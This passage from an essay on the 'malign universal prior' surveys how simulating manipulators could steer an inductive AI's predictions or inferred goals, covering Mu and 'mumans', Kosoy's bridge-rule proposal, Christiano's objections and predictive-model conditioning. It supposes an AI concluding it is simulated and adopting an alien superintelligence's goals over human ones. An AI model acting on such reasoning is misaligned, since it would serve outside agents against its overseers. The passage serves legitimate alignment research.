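To use this defence, the target has to know how much of its forecast comes from each kind of world, which it can't work out from a single figure of 0.94. It also has to measure the stakes correctly. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers an inductor that gives more weight to situations in which a decision has more influence on the universe. Manipulators could build real planets that resemble the target's and give their inhabitants a worthless region of space that the inductor's measure counts as valuable. In the example, if a simulated decision controlled half a per cent of what the real one does, and the measure overstated that share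 tenfold, the choice would flip. The post is pessimistic about getting the measure right before doing any induction, and reports that Christiano was too.

### Learning what to value

Weighing stakes assumes that the target already knows what it values, and an early discussion of Christiano's argument showed how much depends on that assumption. One participant thought Christiano had understated the danger by limiting it to unusual AI designs that depend on the universal prior. On this view, any realistic AI has to predict an environment too complex to simulate, so it must reason about that environment abstractly. If it has good reason to think that an alien superintelligence called Mu wants to simulate it, it should conclude that it is probably in Mu's simulation.

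An AI with settled goals can act as if it were outside, because its copies outside have much more influence. But an AI may have to learn its goals by inferring what people want from their behaviour. In that case, Mu can simulate beings, which the participant called "mumans", who behave exactly like humans until some crucial moment but really want what Mu wants. An AI that thinks it is probably watching mumans will infer Mu's goals from behaviour that would otherwise have led it to infer human goals.

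Another participant saw no problem, since Mu can interfere only with the AIs it simulates, and a real AI that ignored simulations would learn the right goals. But nobody in the discussion had a formal definition that would distinguish the simulation hypotheses the AI should ignore from all the others. The person who replied to the original objection conceded that every credible proposal for recovering someone's goals involves something like the universal prior, but left open whether a deeper understanding would make the problem disappear.

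A comment on *Some problems with making induction benign* proposes a partial remedy that relies on the coalition's need for accuracy. Whenever the target observes the person it is learning from, any program that predicted something false about them loses weight. Manipulators will therefore make their programs agree with the honest one until late in the history they predict. The AI could mostly disregard the times when its surviving programs disagree and learn what the person is trying to achieve from the period when they agree. It would learn only intermediate goals, such as staying alive or keeping options open. The post's reply calls this a decent approach for someone who is content with such goals and plans to build something better with the result.

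### Reasoning from one's own observations

Kosoy, who wrote the story about the wizards, blames theories that refer directly to an agent's own observations. Such theories need what she calls bridge rules to connect the world to those observations. Manipulators save most of the bits that these rules require, regardless of how well their theory explains the world.

She proposes instead an agent whose theories describe the physical world, with no bridge rules. Anyone who proposes that manipulators are at work would then have to say what this explains about the laws of physics that the true theory doesn't. She claims only to have removed the manipulators' astronomical advantage, not to have eliminated them. An agent could then use a confidence threshold and decline to act when programs with a substantial share of the weight disagree. In the choice between A and B, the intended model's 10% would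 be enough to trigger a warning.

Christiano doubted that removing bridge rules would bring the honest program close enough. A threshold is useless once manipulators have more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so the honest program must be within about 30 bits of theirs. The invented lengths from earlier gave the manipulators a lead of 23 to 33 bits, a range that includes this limit. He also thought that manipulators would keep their advantage from concentrating on important decisions unless the agent evaluated its actions by their consequences everywhere instead of predicting its experiences. Even this agent would be vulnerable if it had to learn its values from its experiences, as in the case of Mu.

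Kosoy's agent would not rule out simulators on principle. In her example, a theory of which universes simulators like to create could explain the exact value of a physical constant that nothing else explained, and it would then be rational to take the simulators into account. She also suspects, but has not proved, that two agents in the same universe who reason her way would reach the same beliefs. If so, the oracle and the farmer could not both have been right from their own points of view.

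*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar diagnosis to AI systems that learn to predict data, such as language models. It compares them to a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show. If the system's model picks out particular physical cameras, what a simulated camera would show is irrelevant to its task. If it considers any process that could have produced its data, as Solomonoff's rule does, the candidates include simulated cameras, and whoever runs the simulation can influence its predictions.

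Hubinger and colleagues saw no way to solve this by choosing the system's inputs carefully, because a simulator could reproduce any input, and a very unlikely input could make a simulation seem more probable. They had some hope that a system would never represent the possibility of simulation, since it doesn't need to in training, but a general search for explanations would find it anyway. A system could also consider the possibility and refuse to give in to it, as a person might refuse blackmail. That would require something more like an agent, and they were studying pure predictors in order to avoid building one.

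Christiano thinks the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. He argues that an inductor that finds and runs a program much cleverer than its user is making poor use of its computing power, because the user could have been that clever instead. Kosoy objected that the inductor only needs a theory of what the manipulators would do and doesn't have to run them. Christiano agreed that this was less wasteful, but still thought it better for an agent to learn directly what such minds know than to predict the world by reasoning about their predictions.
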